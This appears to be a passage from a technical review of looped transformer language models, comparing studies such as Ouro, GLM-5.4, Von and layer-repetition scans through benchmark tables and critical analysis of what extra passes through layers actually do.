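A fairer comparison is with an ordinary model of the same size, which Geiping and colleagues trained on the same data for 180 billion tokens. After the same amount of training, the looped model with 32 loops led by 11.5 points on HellaSwag, 7.4 on SciQ, 7.2 on GSM8K, 2.2 on ARC-Challenge and 1.4 on MMLU. They argue that the advantage is greatest on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge and smaller on tasks such as SciQ, but the looped model's lead was larger on SciQ. The GSM8K result is better evidence for their claim, since the looped model's 9.0%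 is five times the ordinary model's 1.8%, though both scores are low.

The ordinary model had the same number of parameters as the looped model but did far less computation. Training the looped model took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would. The comparison therefore shows that more computation can help without new parameters, but it doesn't show that a loop is as good as new layers.

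The number of loops before a model's prediction settles is a poor measure of how much reasoning a subject requires. In a separate test, Geiping and colleagues let the model stop looping on each token once another pass hardly changed its prediction. On MMLU questions, it stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took about 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios. This may be because mathematical text contains more tokens that are easy to predict, such as repeated symbols.

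The hidden states also behave differently from those in a frozen model. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the repeated block in Qwen3-1.7B pulls its input towards a stable point. In the recurrent model, the hidden states of many tokens do settle at a stable point. Others follow orbits, such as those for the "3" in a GSM8K problem about a three-egg omelette, and some drift steadily in one direction, which the model could use to count its loops. Geiping and colleagues observed these patterns but did not test whether the model's answers depend on them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that each layer in a loop often has its own stable point, so the hidden states follow much the same path on each pass. Within each pass, the layers tend to go through stages like those of an ordinary model.

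### Equal parameters and equal depth

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared each looped model with two ordinary ones. In its notation, k ⊗ L is a model that runs k layers L times. The ordinary model k ⊗ 1 has the same number of parameters as k ⊗ L but less depth, while kL ⊗ 1 has the same depth and computation but L times as many layers with their own weights.

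They began with three artificial tasks. In the first, the model adds up to 32 three-digit numbers and must give the total at once. In the second, it looks back through 256 letters for an earlier occurrence of the last letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this up to 32 times. In the third, it solves school-style arithmetic problems written in symbols, with every result taken modulo 7 (the remainder after division by 7). The table gives percentage accuracy for the extreme case of a single layer.

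| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Ordinary model of equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
| 32 steps back through the letters | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
| Arithmetic problems | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 loops) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

One layer's weights are evidently enough for all three tasks if the model can apply them repeatedly. But each task consists of the same small operation done many times, which is the kind of task that suits a loop best. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy was 24.5% with one loop, 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight, so each doubling helped less than the one before.

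Ordinary text is a harder test because a language model also has to store many facts. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. They also trained models of 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers, each both without looping and with its layers looped to reach a depth of 24. They tested the models on 19 tasks in four groups: questions answered from memory, questions about a supplied text, mathematical word problems and simple reasoning exercises.

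To compare the groups, they calculated how much of the gap between the two ordinary models the loop closed:

share = (looped − shallow) / (deep − shallow)

If the shallow model scored 20%, the deep one 30% and the looped one 28%, looping would have closed 80% of the gap between the first two. In the reported results, looping closed more of the gap on reasoning than on recall. On some reasoning tasks, the looped model beat the deep one, although it was worse at predicting ordinary text. This matters because a model that was simply better overall should have improved at everything. The percentage can be misleading when the gap is small, because with a gap of two points, a one-point change in the looped model's score could raise it from 50% to 100%.

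Saunshi and colleagues also trained ordinary models with a penalty that pushed different layers towards similar weights. They report that this gave some of the same reasoning advantage without making text prediction worse. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on saving parameters, and may come from having successive layers do similar things.

### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tested recall and reasoning more directly using invented facts. They generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 imaginary people, each with a gender, birth date, university, degree subject and employer drawn at random. Because the facts are random, one can calculate how much information a model needs to know them. For instance, an employer picked from 256 companies would take eight bits.

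They trained small models of 1 to 40 million parameters on these biographies, showing each person a thousand times. The models stored about two bits of these facts per parameter, whether they ran once or looped four times. This is the clearest result on how looping affects knowledge, because it measures storage directly rather than through a benchmark that mixes recall with other skills.

The task in the second experiment required few facts but a lot of processing. The model received a nested arithmetic expression and had to give the result modulo 23 without any intermediate steps. For example, the expression + * a b c means (a × b) + c. Zhu and colleagues trained models on expressions with up to 10, 16 or 24 operations and tested each model on the longest expressions in its training range.

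| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

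Loops helped every model, and three layers run four times did far better on the longest expressions than twelve separate layers, which take the same compute to run. The twelve-layer model could in principle have learned the same solution by giving several layers the same weights, so the result probably shows that a looped model finds a repeating procedure more easily with the same training budget. However, six layers run twice scored 5.9 points below the twelve-layer model on expressions with 16 operations.

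*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) summarises two studies of questions that require a model to combine stored facts, such as who taught someone's instructor. Kohli and colleagues found that the number of loops needed for a correct answer rises in steps with the number of facts in the chain. Fu and colleagues found that a model may already have worked out the intermediate person (here, the instructor) and still fail, because the information can be read from the hidden state but is not in the form the next loop needs. The output of one pass can therefore be mismatched with the input needed by the next, even in a model trained to loop.

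### Ouro and the number of loops

Zhu and colleagues also built two full-sized language models, Ouro 1.4B and Ouro 2.6B, and trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro has no separate opening or closing layers. It runs its whole stack of layers (24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger) four times. They started with eight loops but cut this to four when training became unstable.

After each loop, Ouro makes a complete prediction of the next token, and a small exit gate estimates whether it should stop there. If p(t) is the probability of stopping after loop t and L(t) is the prediction error at that point, training minimises

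Σ p(t)L(t) − βH(p).

H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when every loop is equally likely to be the last. Without this term, the gate would soon stop at the fourth loop every time, because later loops predict better and favoring them would give them still more of the training. After the gate alone was trained further, the model scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% with all four.

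The scores at fixed numbers of loops do not divide neatly into reasoning and knowledge. The first two rows below are for the basic version of Ouro 1.4B, and the last is for a version that Zhu and colleagues trained to write out its reasoning. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
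| MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 64.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 44.6% | 68.0% | 74.4% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 66.8% |

Scores on the knowledge tests rise by 26 and 31 points with three extra loops, even though loops added no storage in the biography experiment. These findings are compatible because a model trained to finish in four loops may not have retrieved a fact after the first, just as an ordinary model may not have retrieved it a quarter of the way through its layers. MMLU also contains problems that need calculation. Measuring what loops add to knowledge at this scale would require comparing the looped model with an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, rather than with the looped model stopped after one loop.

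Ouro's scores fall when it runs more loops than it did in training. The smaller model's scores drop mildly, but the larger model's score on OlympiadBench falls from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight. Most of Ouro's training used exactly four loops, while Geiping and colleagues varied the number throughout training and found no such collapse at 32 or 64. This suggests that a model must be trained with varying numbers of loops before it can run more of them without a large loss of accuracy, though Ouro and Geiping's model differ in many other ways.

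Ouro also depends on what its later loops store in the KV cache. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the fourth loop's entries while the model generated its answer, it scored 78.85% on GSM8K, compared with 78.92% when they kept the entries from every loop. With only the first loop's entries, it scored 18.73%. The frozen Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by contrast, worked well with entries from before the loop.

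Mathematics is Ouro's strongest area relative to other companies' models. The table compares the smaller Ouro model with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has almost three times as many parameters but needs a similar amount of computation per token.

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B, 4 loops | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| BBH | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% |
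| MATH-500 | 82.4% | 59.6% |

The pattern is consistent with loops helping reasoning and parameters holding knowledge, but differences in training data could also produce it. Ouro's later training stages were rich in mathematics and included worked solutions, while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Ouro. The small controlled experiments are therefore better evidence than these scores.

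### Three loops, or three times as many layers

Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, ran a controlled comparison on ordinary text, with models of about 200 million parameters and 14 billion tokens of training. Their looped model has 12 layers, each of which can run up to three times before the next one starts. Every extra pass is a kind of damped step, but the model learns the size of the step instead of using a fixed fraction:

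hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + aₜ f(hₜ₋₁)

At the start of training, aₜ is about 0.001, so looping changes almost nothing until the model learns to use it. The model also learns when to stop looping. Each layer's final output is an average of the outputs from its passes, weighted by the probability of stopping after each one.

Models this small solve almost no mathematics problems, so Frey and colleagues measured how well the models predict the correct solution, in bits per byte. A lower number means the model gave the correct text a higher probability. For a group of tests they call commonsense, they used both this measure and accuracy.

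| Model | Parameters | Commonsense accuracy | Commonsense bits per byte | Maths bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 200 million | 47.7% | 0.859 | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 loops | 200 million | 50.1% | 0.813 | 1.687 |
| 36 layers | 332 million | 52.3% | 0.780 | 1.801 |
| 12 wider layers | 210 million | 45.9% | 0.823 | 2.108 |
| 12 layers, loops and memory | 210 million | 51.1% | 0.794 | 1.616 |

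Loops lowered the mathematics figure by 22%, though this measures better prediction, not more problems solved. The commonsense figure fell by 5%. By Saunshi and colleagues' formula, these numbers mean that loops closed 58% of the gap to the 36-layer model on commonsense and 131% on mathematics, where they helped more than the extra layers did. This supports the contrast well, because the 36-layer model takes about as much compute to run. Allowing more loops helped little. The mathematics figure was slightly worse with up to five loops than with three, and was 1.659 with up to seven.

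Frey and colleagues added memory banks to supply the missing knowledge. These are tables of learned vectors that each layer can look up. Each layer has 1,024 entries of its own and shares another 512 with the other layers. A gate controls how much of the retrieved information enters the hidden state. They tried gates that started nearly closed, half open and nearly open. The gates that started nearly open did best, as the bottom row of the table shows.

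The evidence that memory restores knowledge is weaker than the evidence on mathematics. With the other two gate settings, commonsense accuracy was 47.2% and 48.1%, below that of the looped model without memory. The accuracies Frey and colleagues list for single tests all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 128. If each of the eight tests had 128 questions, the standard error of the average would be about 1.5 points, more than the one point that memory added at its best. The bits-per-byte figures are more precise and favour memory with open gates. But widening the ordinary model's feed-forward steps, a simpler change that also added 10 million parameters, improved its commonsense bits per byte by 0.036, while memory improved the looped model's by 0.019. Frey and colleagues did not train a looped model with wider feed-forward steps, which is the comparison that would show whether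 memory has any special value.

The "commonsense" group is also an imprecise proxy for stored facts, because it includes LAMBADA and QASPER, which supply much of the needed information in the prompt.

The training did not directly reward or penalize looping. Even so, later layers learned to loop more than early ones, and they began only after the model had become fairly good at predicting text. The lower rate of looping in early layers is consistent with results from frozen models, where repeating those layers does damage.

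### Converting a finished model

Training a large looped model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have started from models that were already trained, sometimes to make them smaller. In *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2025) replaced the 18 layers of Gemma 2B with nine that run twice, then trained the result on 60 billion tokens to imitate the original's predictions. The method worked best when the nine layers started as copies of layers taken at intervals through the original stack, including the first and the last.

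The converted model has about a billion parameters and scored up to 13.5 percentage points higher than an unlooped model of that size. Much of the difference could come from the converted model's inherited weights, which had already been trained on three trillion tokens, whereas the unlooped model started from random weights. Bae and colleagues also say that the converted model can match the full-sized Gemma, but they compared it with a version of Gemma that had been trained further on the same public text, which had lowered its scores.

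In a second version, every pass through a shared layer gets a small correction of its own. For a shared weight matrix W′, the layer computes

W′x + BAx,

where B and A are narrow matrices that differ between the first pass and the second. The corrections add few parameters and improved performance. Two layers at different depths of an ordinary model can therefore share most of their weights but apparently not all of them, which is consistent with the finding from Llama2-7B that middle layers do different work.

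Conversion can also be used to try to make a model more capable without making it larger. The fine-tuning experiments on Qwen models gave conflicting results about whether this works in any but the smallest. The Chinese company Z.ai has now tried it on a far larger model. Its GLM-5.4, announced on 23 November 2026, starts from the finished GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, and runs 28 of its layers twice.

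Z.ai makes two claims for this design, based on different evidence. The first comes from a controlled comparison on a model with 30 billion parameters. According to a Russian news report, iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), converting the model noticeably improved its performance, especially in mathematics, scientific reasoning and tasks with long texts, and added about 10% to the training cost. A controlled comparison is a suitable test, but without published scores nobody outside the company can judge the size of the gain.

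The second claim is that GLM-5.4 itself performs like models with two to three trillion parameters. When Z.ai announced the model, it had published neither full benchmark tables nor independent results, and it was withholding the weights until it finished further safety work. Even a high score would not isolate the effect of the loop, because GLM-5.4 also gained the ability to process images and improved at programming. To isolate that effect, Z.ai would have to give GLM-5 the same further training without the second pass. The comparison at 30 billion parameters is not a substitute, because results on smaller models conflict on how the benefit changes with size.

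According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari*, Z.ai also says that converting a finished model into a looped one works better than training a looped model from scratch with the same computation. It says that looped models trained from scratch do worse than ordinary models at equal computation. Saunshi and colleagues also found that looped models did worse at text prediction, but not at some reasoning tasks.

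The technical changes address problems also seen in frozen models. For each token, GLM-5.4 adjusts how far the second pass can move the hidden state, which resembles damping with a learned strength. The second pass also reuses most of the cache entries from the first and makes new ones only for nearby text. GLM-5.4 attends to only some earlier tokens, and the second pass uses the same selection as the first. Chen and colleagues did something similar with the router in mixture-of-experts models.

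### Reasoning that no longer appears in the text

When a model reasons in writing, people can read its partial sums, rejected answers and changes of plan, but loops can move some of these steps into hidden states. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can, in theory, simulate T steps of written reasoning with T loops. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that GLM-5.4 used 10–14% fewer reasoning tokens on some of Z.ai's tests because part of the computation had moved into the loops, so most of the written reasoning evidently remained. In GLM-5.4, Ouro and the model by Geiping and colleagues, the loops take place within a single token. After a limited number of passes the model must produce a word, and the next token starts from that word, with access to earlier tokens only through the cache. In Coconut, a method that Zhu and colleagues contrast with their own, the final hidden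 state becomes the next input, so a model can take many steps without writing anything. Ouro makes a readable prediction after every loop, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these predictions agree better with the final answer than written reasoning does. However, the predictions show a reader only when the model changed its answer, while a written argument may also let the reader find a mistake in the reasoning.

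## Separate units, gradual refinement or mere tolerance

There are three main explanations of what a second pass does in a model trained without a loop. Ng believes that pretraining forms units of several layers, and that each unit carries out a complete operation. The middle layers may instead all refine one estimate step by step, so extra steps refine it further. Or the model may merely tolerate the repetition, in which case a search through thousands of blocks finds the ones that did well by chance.

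### What each explanation predicts

Ng compares the block he repeated in Qwen2-72B to a recipe. One layer might break a complex representation into parts, the next might find relationships between the parts, and the last would deliver the result. On this view, repeating a single layer helps little, but repeating the whole block lets the model improve its result. Repetition should therefore fail if the block omits a step or includes one from a neighbouring recipe. Ng's scan of GLM-4.7 fits this prediction well, because the gain in arithmetic appeared and vanished abruptly as he moved the end of the block.

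Under gradual refinement, suppose each of ten layers removes a tenth of the error it receives. After ten layers, 35% of the error is left (0.9¹⁰). Repeating any one layer reduces this to 31%, and repeating any five reduces it to 21%. Repeating almost any middle layer should then help a little, repeating longer blocks should help more, and the exact boundaries of the block should hardly matter. This view fits the residual stream, and it explains why a model can lose a middle layer with little damage.

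Tolerance requires no special structure. If a second pass changes the hidden state only slightly, most answers stay the same and a few close ones change. Repeating some blocks will raise the score by chance, and repeating others will raise it because the model drops fewer digits or follows the answer format more closely. Repeating the average block should bring no gain, and the best blocks should lose most of their advantage on new questions because of selection bias.

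| Test | Separate units | Refinement by similar layers | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one layer | No gain | Small gain almost anywhere in the middle | No gain on average |
| Move a block's edge by one layer | Gain collapses | Little difference | Random difference |
| Repeat two useful blocks | Gains roughly add | Second block adds less | No reliable gain |
| Delete part of a block | As bad as deleting all of it | Damage grows with each layer | Little damage |

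Before scanning blocks, Ng tried repeating single middle layers several times each. The results were almost always worse, and the few improvements were within the noise. He concluded that the layers don't perform independent refinement, because if they did, repeating any of them would help at least slightly.

That argument works only if the layers are interchangeable. Suppose that layer 20 corrects one kind of error and layer 21 another. Running layer 20 again immediately achieves nothing, because it has already corrected errors of that kind. There is more for it to correct only after other layers have changed the estimate. Refinement by specialised layers therefore also predicts that repeating a block will help and repeating a single layer won't. The recipe differs from refinement in having a definite beginning and end.

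### One layer or a whole block

Ng's validation results for Qwen3.5-27B fit poorly with the recipe. Repeating layer 33 alone gave 94% of the best eight-layer block's gain on EQ-Bench and 64% of its gain on arithmetic. If layers 30 to 34 perform one complete operation, as *LLM Neuroanatomy II* suggests, then layer 33 is only one of five steps, and repeating it alone should have helped little. Ng acknowledges, half in jest, that calling it a block of one layer makes a nicer story. But if a unit can be as short as one layer, experiments on block size can no longer count against the theory.

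Simple refinement does not fit much better, because repeating seven more layers added only 0.0064 to the EQ-Bench gain. Many different repeats may shift the model's emotion ratings in much the same way, for example by making them less extreme. The ratings could then agree better with the reference answers without any improvement in social inference. Comparing the average and spread of the ratings with and without the repeat would be an easy first check.

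It is also unclear whether layer 33 is special. Ng's frontier lists only the best configuration at each size, so layer 32 could have scored almost as well without being listed. In the scan of Qwen3-4B, repeating a single layer improved the total score for 14 of the 36 layers, though the tests were very short. The 97 single-layer results that Ng remeasured would show whether Qwen3.5-27B has one useful layer or many.

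*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) offers a much better controlled comparison. A typed decision model reads a question with a fixed list of answers and gives each answer a probability in a single pass, so it cannot write out its reasoning. Most of the analysis concerns Von, an encoder with 28 layers and 395 million parameters. In an encoder, tokens can also attend to later text.

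They fine-tuned Von with a damped loop, training it to work with one, two, three or four passes. In the main version, layers 9 to 17 loop as a block. Two passes through a block of three layers, A, B and C, would run in the order ABCABC. Other versions either finish all the passes through one layer before starting the next (AABBCC) or split the nine layers into smaller blocks and loop each in turn. The table shows how much accuracy rose between one pass and several on problems that need long chains of reasoning.

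| Layers that loop together | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| 9–17 as one block | 8.7 |
| 10–16 as one block | 8.6 |
| 9–17 in blocks of 4 and 5 | 7.9 |
| 9–17 in blocks of 2, 5 and 2 | 6.8 |
| 9–17 in three blocks of 3 | 5.9 |
| 9–17 in four blocks of 2 and a single layer | 4.0 |
| 9–17, each layer separately | 1.5 |
| All 28, each layer separately | 1.5 |

The versions that split layers 9 to 17 all use the same amount of computation, and the 28-layer version uses almost the same. Berghaus and colleagues tried eight ways of looping layers separately, with different step sizes and ways of combining the passes, and each gained 0.8 to 1.7 points. Small changes to the hidden state do not explain the difference, since in two of these versions the state moved 3.0 and 6.8 times as far as in one pass, compared with only 1.5 times for the block loop.

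They conclude that the separate loops fail because later layers never send anything back to earlier ones. If a story states that B is left of A and C is above B, one layer might fetch the position of B, and a later layer might use it to work out the position of C. Repeating the first layer immediately would only fetch the position of B again, but repeating it after the later layer has run would let it fetch the position of C.

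This is good evidence that the middle layers of Von do different things and need to repeat as a sequence. However, the results don't show that the sequence works only as a whole. The gain shrank gradually as the blocks got smaller, and leaving out the block's first and last layers made no significant difference. If the sequence had to run exactly from layer 9 to layer 17, removing both ends should have eliminated the gain.

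Fine-tuning may have blurred the boundaries, because the layers could adapt to whichever loop they were given. The experiment shows which loops a pretrained model can learn to use, but is only indirect evidence of how pretraining organised it. The comparisons also use only one model and questions that the researchers used while designing it.

Berghaus and colleagues also looped the same block in a version of Von that they fine-tuned without a loop. Four passes barely changed accuracy on longer problems (70.7%, compared with 70.6% without looping), while the loop-trained model reached 85.7%. On tasks from new sources, the untrained loop lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 73.6%. If pretraining had formed a unit in layers 9 to 17 that only needed to run again, one would expect some gain even without loop training. But they simply took the middle third of the stack, and a search like Ng's might have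 found a better block.

A single layer can learn a complete step if the model is trained with loops from the start. Saunshi and colleagues taught one layer to add 32 numbers by running it 12 times, and Frey and colleagues improved the prediction of mathematical solutions by repeating each layer in place. Von may need a longer sequence because ordinary pretraining had already divided the work among several layers, which is part of what Ng proposes, but the tasks and measures in these studies differ too much for us to be sure.

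### What the extra passes do in a trained loop

Berghaus and colleagues also examined the answer after each pass. In one task, a story describes a series of swaps among four objects in four boxes, and the model must say where one object ends up. Von had trained on stories with up to four swaps. The table shows its accuracy on longer stories when the researchers sent the hidden state from each pass straight to the later layers.

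| State used for the answer | 6 swaps | 8 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without a loop | 76.5% | 44.2% |
| After pass 1 of 4 | 56.8% | 34.1% |
| After pass 2 | 80.7% | 46.2% |
| After pass 3 | 94.8% | 63.1% |
| After pass 4 | 98.3% | 74.6% |

The model could produce these figures by carrying out a swap or two on each pass, or it might improve its estimate of the final location as a whole. Berghaus and colleagues looked for intermediate steps by training simple classifiers to read the object's location after each swap from the hidden state. On stories with six swaps, the classifiers' accuracy for the final location rose steadily from 35% to 92%, but they could read the location halfway through the story at most about half the time. Berghaus and colleagues take this as a sign of refinement, but note that the model could store the intermediate locations in a form that their classifiers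 miss.

Damping accounts for some of the gradual improvement, since each pass applies only a quarter of the change the block computes. The state after pass 1 has completed only part of an ordinary step, which is why it does worse than the model without a loop. The final accuracy is more informative, because no single pass came close to it.

The gain also depends on which part of the text the passes change. In a task about spatial relations, Berghaus and colleagues let the loop change the hidden states of only some tokens. Within the story, changing the states of only the statements needed for the answer worked about as well as changing them all, while changing those of only the irrelevant statements barely helped. If any small disturbance could produce the gain, the choice of statements should have mattered much less. The result comes from one training run with a loop that the model had learned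 to use, so it does not rule out tolerance as the explanation for gains in frozen models.

### Combining blocks and adding passes

When Ng repeated three more blocks of Qwen3.5-27B along with (24, 35), the combined gain was less than the sum of the separate gains. The arithmetic test had little room left for improvement, but on EQ-Bench the unmodified model was 0.2606 short of a perfect score. Repeating (24, 35) alone raised the EQ-Bench score by 0.0900, or 35% of the shortfall, and repeating all four blocks raised it by 0.1275.

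Gradual refinement should give diminishing returns. Repeating the 11 layers of block (24, 35) removed 35% of the error. If every repeated layer removed the same share of the remaining error, another 20 layers would remove 54% of what was left. The three added blocks contain 20 layers but removed only 22%. That is too little for refinement by similar layers, although the 35% is probably too high because Ng picked (24, 35) as the best of thousands of blocks.

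The result is compatible with separate units too. If one unit supplies another's input, a better output from the first may leave the second with less to improve. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* also mentions that some combinations cancel each other out. The gains don't add up, however, which is evidence against the idea that the units are independent and that one could improve a model simply by collecting useful blocks.

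A more direct test would be to choose two blocks of equal length, b and c, in advance and compare the effects of one extra pass through each, two extra passes through b alone, and two extra passes through c alone. All three versions add the same number of layer executions. If repeating both blocks worked best on new questions, b and c would contribute different things. If all three versions did equally well, the extra computation would matter more than its location.

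Even in a trained loop, more passes do not steadily improve accuracy. In Von, going from four passes to eight, with smaller steps over the same total distance, raised accuracy on longer problems by another 1.5 points. Berghaus and colleagues also kept the original step size and continued past the point where training had stopped. At twice the usual distance, accuracy on stories with eight swaps rose by 9.4 points, but at four times the distance, accuracy on the spatial task was about 15 points lower. Much of that loss came from the growing length of the hidden state, since rescaling the state before the later layers recovered most of the accuracy. The loop therefore doesn't settle on a final answer that further passes would leave unchanged, although the simplest idea of refinement implies that it should.

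### Models that grow by copying their own layers

Depth growing trains a shallow model and then copies its middle layers to make a deeper one, which trains further. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compare this method with looping to find out whether both improve reasoning for the same reason. They studied models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. To reach 24 layers, the larger grown model starts with four and adds four at a time, so it goes through six stages. Stage i receives

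i/(1 + 2 + … + 6) = i/21

of the 170,000 growth steps, which gives the full-sized model the most time. Because the early stages are shallow, the whole procedure needs only about 80% of the usual training computation. The copied layers start with identical weights but can then change separately. The finished model runs each layer once, just like an ordinary model.

The table compares LIDAS, the better of the two growing methods, with ordinary and looped versions of the larger model. The "reasoning primitives" are short artificial tasks, such as copying a sequence of words or finding the value of h from h = c, c = e and e = 9.

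| Model | Separate layers | Layer passes | Facts from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| All layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Middle four run four times | 12 | 24 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |

The grown model gained 13 points on the primitives and almost five on word problems without losing factual knowledge. Both looped models also beat the ordinary 24-layer model on the primitives, with half as many separate layers. But doubling the ordinary model's depth from 12 to 24 layers left its score on the primitives unchanged and more than doubled its score on word problems. The primitives evidently measure something narrower than mathematical reasoning, and they consist of the kind of repetitive operation one would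 expect a loop to help with.

Kapl and colleagues then looked inside the models. The late layers changed the predictions more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, and the residual stream grew more slowly. Their attention steps' contributions rose and fell in a cycle of four layers. Within each group of four, one layer drew directly on the outputs of most earlier layers, while the ordinary model had no such regular pattern. Because the grown and looped models share these features, Kapl and colleagues argue that growing and looping improve reasoning through a common form of iterative computation.

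The cycle is weak evidence for this, because the grown model started as copies of a four-layer block and some of the pattern may be left over from those copies. Nobody has yet removed the pattern and shown that the reasoning gain disappears with it. If Kapl and colleagues are right, however, the model combines refinement with multi-layer units by repeating a similar operation across its depth, with each repetition taking several layers that do different things.

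They also swapped layers near the middle of each model. A model that loops the same four layers six times did much worse after a single swap, both on LAMBADA and on variable assignments. The ordinary model, the grown model and the model that loops only its middle layers were far more robust. Robustness to swapping is poor evidence that middle layers refine a shared estimate, because the fully looped model was the most fragile even though it is the one that most certainly repeats an operation.

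The repetition experiment is the most relevant to Ng's claims. Kapl and colleagues repeated blocks of four middle layers in the finished models, without further training. This improved the grown models' accuracy at copying real words by up to a factor of two. The first repetition brought most of the gain, the second usually gave the best score, and further ones often lowered it. The ordinary model rarely gained anything. Tolerance alone cannot explain this difference, since the ordinary model had tolerated swaps about as well as the grown one. The results also don't support Ng's view that useful circuits are a general property of transformers, although the ordinary model was small and a scan of every block size might have found one.

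Repetition became more useful when training included it. During the last 15% of training, Kapl and colleagues used more mathematical text and ran one block twice. They compared the result with the same model trained on the same text without the repeat.

| Repeated block | Ordinary model, GSM8K | Grown model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| Layers 8–11 | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Layers 12–15 | 11.8% | 15.5% |

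Both models improved with either block, though the grown model improved more. So two blocks that share no layers can both learn to be useful when repeated. For the ordinary model, this is easier to explain if training adapts the layers to the loop than if pretraining has already formed one unit with fixed boundaries.

### Whether deeper layers build on earlier results

Both the recipe and step-by-step refinement assume that later layers build on earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how far this is true, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added to the hidden state. The change was often considerable when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, and much smaller when it was in the second half.

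Csordás and colleagues found that the late layers still mattered for predicting the next token. But when they skipped a layer only at earlier positions, nearly all layers in the second half had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. The intermediate predictions also began to resemble the final ones at about the middle of the stack. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers and combines information and the second half mostly refines the prediction of the current token. Most of these measurements come from only ten GSM8K problems.

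They then asked whether harder problems use more of the stack. If a model solved a problem by computing one result and passing it to deeper layers for the next step, a longer chain should make later layers more important. They summarised this with a depth score,

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ,

where l is the layer number and eₗ is the average effect of skipping that layer on later computation. The score did not rise with the difficulty of MATH problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. They used 20 examples for each level, so the test could have missed a small increase. Harder MATH problems also have longer written solutions, and a model that writes out more steps may not need more depth for any one token.

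In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on averages over difficulty levels, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's hidden state with an uninformative average at each depth in turn, to see how deep in the stack that token still mattered. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers remained important until about the middle of the stack and hardly mattered afterwards. If the model had worked through the problem from left to right, the later numbers should have mattered until deeper in the stack than the earlier ones.

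These results are hard to reconcile with a recipe in which each layer completes one step of the user's problem, but they are compatible with a recipe for some smaller operation within a single token's prediction. Csordás and colleagues found pairs of layers in which the later layer directly used the output of the earlier one, and the two layers were not always close together. If layers 20 and 35 formed such a circuit, Ng's scan could repeat it only by also repeating the 14 layers between them. The boundaries of the best block would then be weak evidence of which layers belong to the circuit.

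They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same kind of work over more, smaller steps. This favours gradual refinement, although the same separate units could also be stretched over more layers in a deeper model.

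If the second half of the layers mainly refines predictions, repeating it should improve the choice of the next token more than the ability to follow a long argument. Ng's best block in Qwen2-72B begins just after the midpoint, and he chose it using tests that required immediate answers. However, the division that Csordás and colleagues found may lie at a different depth in Qwen2-72B, and repeating Ng's block also improved scores on long murder mysteries.

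Training can change how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on mathematics from scratch, and in these models later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was greater in a model that shares weights between layers, especially when it was trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. The architecture therefore allows steps to build on one another across layers, even though they found no sign of this in large models trained on ordinary text.

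### Deleting layers and scoring each task separately

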